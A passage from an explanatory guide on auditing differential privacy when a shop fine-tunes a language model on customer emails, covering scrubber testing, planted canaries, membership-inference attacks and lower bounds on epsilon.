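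Misses cluster, though, and at ten identifiers per email, 3,000 identifiers come from only 300 emails. Counting emails is therefore safer than counting identifiers. Finding no misses in 300 emails from 300 different customers shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of emails contain a miss, or up to 1,000 emails in 100,000.

An overall figure can also hide a failure on a rare type of identifier. If only 30 of the 3,000 are order numbers introduced by "my ref is", finding all 30 shows only that the miss rate for that format is below about 10%. The shop should label extra examples of unusual names and formats and report the results for them separately. All of these results apply only to emails like those in the sample, so the shop needs a new sample if it starts selling in another country or adds a chat window.

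Hand-labelling creates a small problem for DP. If the labellers notice a format that the scrubber misses and the shop adds a pattern for it, one customer's email has changed how the scrubber treats everybody else's. The shop can solve this by leaving the sampled customers out of the training data entirely. The scrubber then doesn't depend on the remaining customers' emails, although the guarantee doesn't cover the 300 sampled customers.

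### Planting canaries

A scrubber test shows what goes into training, but the shop also needs to know what comes out. It can plant canaries (invented records) and try to detect them in the finished model. Several kinds are useful because they test different parts of the pipeline:

| Canary | What a leak would suggest |
|---|---|
| A phone number in the usual format | The scrubber didn't run, or failed on an easy case |
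| A number written partly in words, in all ten emails from one invented customer | DP isn't protecting what the scrubber misses |
| A number like that in emails from 40 invented customers | Shared secrets need a better scrubber |
| A whole email with unusual content | The model memorises rare text |

The shop should add the canaries before step 1 so that they pass through the whole pipeline. Repeating a number in ten emails from one invented customer tests the worst case for user-level DP, because each customer can contribute at most ten. *How to DP-fy Your Data* suggests using up to four times as many copies to test secrets that a small group shares. If 40 customers share a secret, the guarantee for that secret weakens to ε = 160, so a leak wouldn't contradict it. But the shop would still learn from the leak that someone like Neil is at risk.

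Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared types of canary by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 models on the Enron emails. For each type, they made 6,000 canaries, inserted a random half into the training data between one and 30 times each, and held back the rest for comparison. One type used a template with an invented name, address, job and phone number. For another, they asked a language model to write a plausible Enron email at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, so these emails were odd but still somewhat like real ones.

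To attack a model, the researchers calculated how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of each canary. An inserted canary should show a larger rise than one held back. The high-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect. Canaries made of random tokens were often harder to detect, probably because the researchers fine-tuned too few parameters to memorise such irregular text.

The choice of canary affected whether a model passed the audit. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model with so little noise that its DP guarantee was meaningless, and inserted each canary once. Only the high-temperature canaries showed worrying leakage. The model would have passed an audit that relied on templates with invented names and phone numbers. The shop therefore needs strange emails among its canaries, even if it worries most about phone numbers.

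If the shop plans to release only synthetic emails, it can test those instead of the model. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned models without DP, generated 100,000 emails from each, trained a second model on those emails, and tested the second model for the original canaries. This attack was much weaker than attacking the fine-tuned model directly, so keeping the model private does help. But it still detected many canaries and reconstructed the ends of some.

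Testing the model is stricter than testing the synthetic emails, and the shop needs to do it only once, whereas it would have to test every new batch of emails. Further training can change what the model reveals, so the shop should generate emails from the exact version it tested.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

An attack can show that a claimed ε is false. Let $D$ include a canary and $D'$ leave it out, and let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker answers "the canary was in the data". The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance of that answer when the canary was there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the chance when it wasn't. Putting these into the definition of DP gives

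$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this to check published code for a DP training method. The code trained models to recognise handwritten digits and claimed ε = 0.21 with δ = 1/100,000. The researchers used one deliberately mislabelled digit as a canary, and trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. Their attack answered "in" for 4,922 of the models with the canary and 174 of those without:

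$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.04922 - 0.00001}{0.00174} \approx 3.3.$$

Some of that could be luck, so they replaced the two rates with cautious limits, at least 4.491% for true positives and at most 0.274% for false positives. This lowers the bound on ε to 2.79, still 13 times the claimed value of 0.21. At ε = 0.21, an attack with that many false positives could have a true positive rate of at most about 0.22%.

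The attack was right only 52% of the time, so reporting its accuracy alone would have made the code look safe. It missed the canary in 95% of the models that had it, but its rare "in" answers were nearly always correct, which is what DP is meant to prevent. The cause was a bug that made the noise too small by a factor of the batch size, 4,096.

Nobody can train a large language model 200,000 times, although Tramèr and colleagues say 1,000 runs would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21. The shop can instead train once with many canaries, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to include it. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for such audits, draws on a result about how many of these coin tosses an attacker can guess. If δ is zero, the number of correct guesses is no better than if each were right with probability

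$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

At ε = 1, the attacker's expected accuracy is at most 73%. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 canaries, each confined to one invented customer, and the attacker guesses 800 correctly. With 95% confidence, the true ε is at least about 1.25, so a claim of ε = 1 would be false. When δ is above zero, the calculation needs an extra allowance that grows with the number of canaries.

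A single run also limits how much an audit can show. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) discusses evidence that, for some algorithms, the lower bound stays below the true ε however many canaries the auditor uses. The bound is also limited by the number of canaries. With 1,000 canaries, even an attacker who guesses every one correctly would show only that ε is at least about 5.8 by the same calculation, so the shop couldn't use this audit to disprove a claim of ε = 8.

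### What a passed audit doesn't prove

If the attack finds nothing, the lower bound on ε is low, but the true value could be anywhere above it. DP covers every possible record and every attack, whereas the audit used one attack on a few thousand records. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if their chosen digit had revealed nothing, that would not have shown the code was private. Mitchell and colleagues call a good audit result necessary but often insufficient.

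The wine experiment shows how a weak attack can give false reassurance. When Ganev and colleagues moved the target inside the range of the other wines, their attack did little better than chance even at ε = 1,000, where the guarantee is meaningless. Its earlier success had come mostly from detecting the leaked range. A team using the same attack could conclude that its generator was private when the attack had missed the leak.

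Canaries also test only for the kinds of secrets that were planted. A model could pass a test that uses planted phone numbers and still repeat that a customer is the only pharmacist in a small town. The shop can plant descriptions like this too, but not every kind that its customers might write.

The shop should therefore check the code as well as the output. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that tests based only on inputs and outputs struggle with long pipelines made of different components, and proposes a "privacy debugger" that looks inside the program. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a one-line check that the length of a batch's combined gradient is no greater than the number of examples multiplied by the most that the code assumes one example can contribute. The gradient exceeded that limit in the faulty code, so the check would have caught the bug without training any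 extra models.
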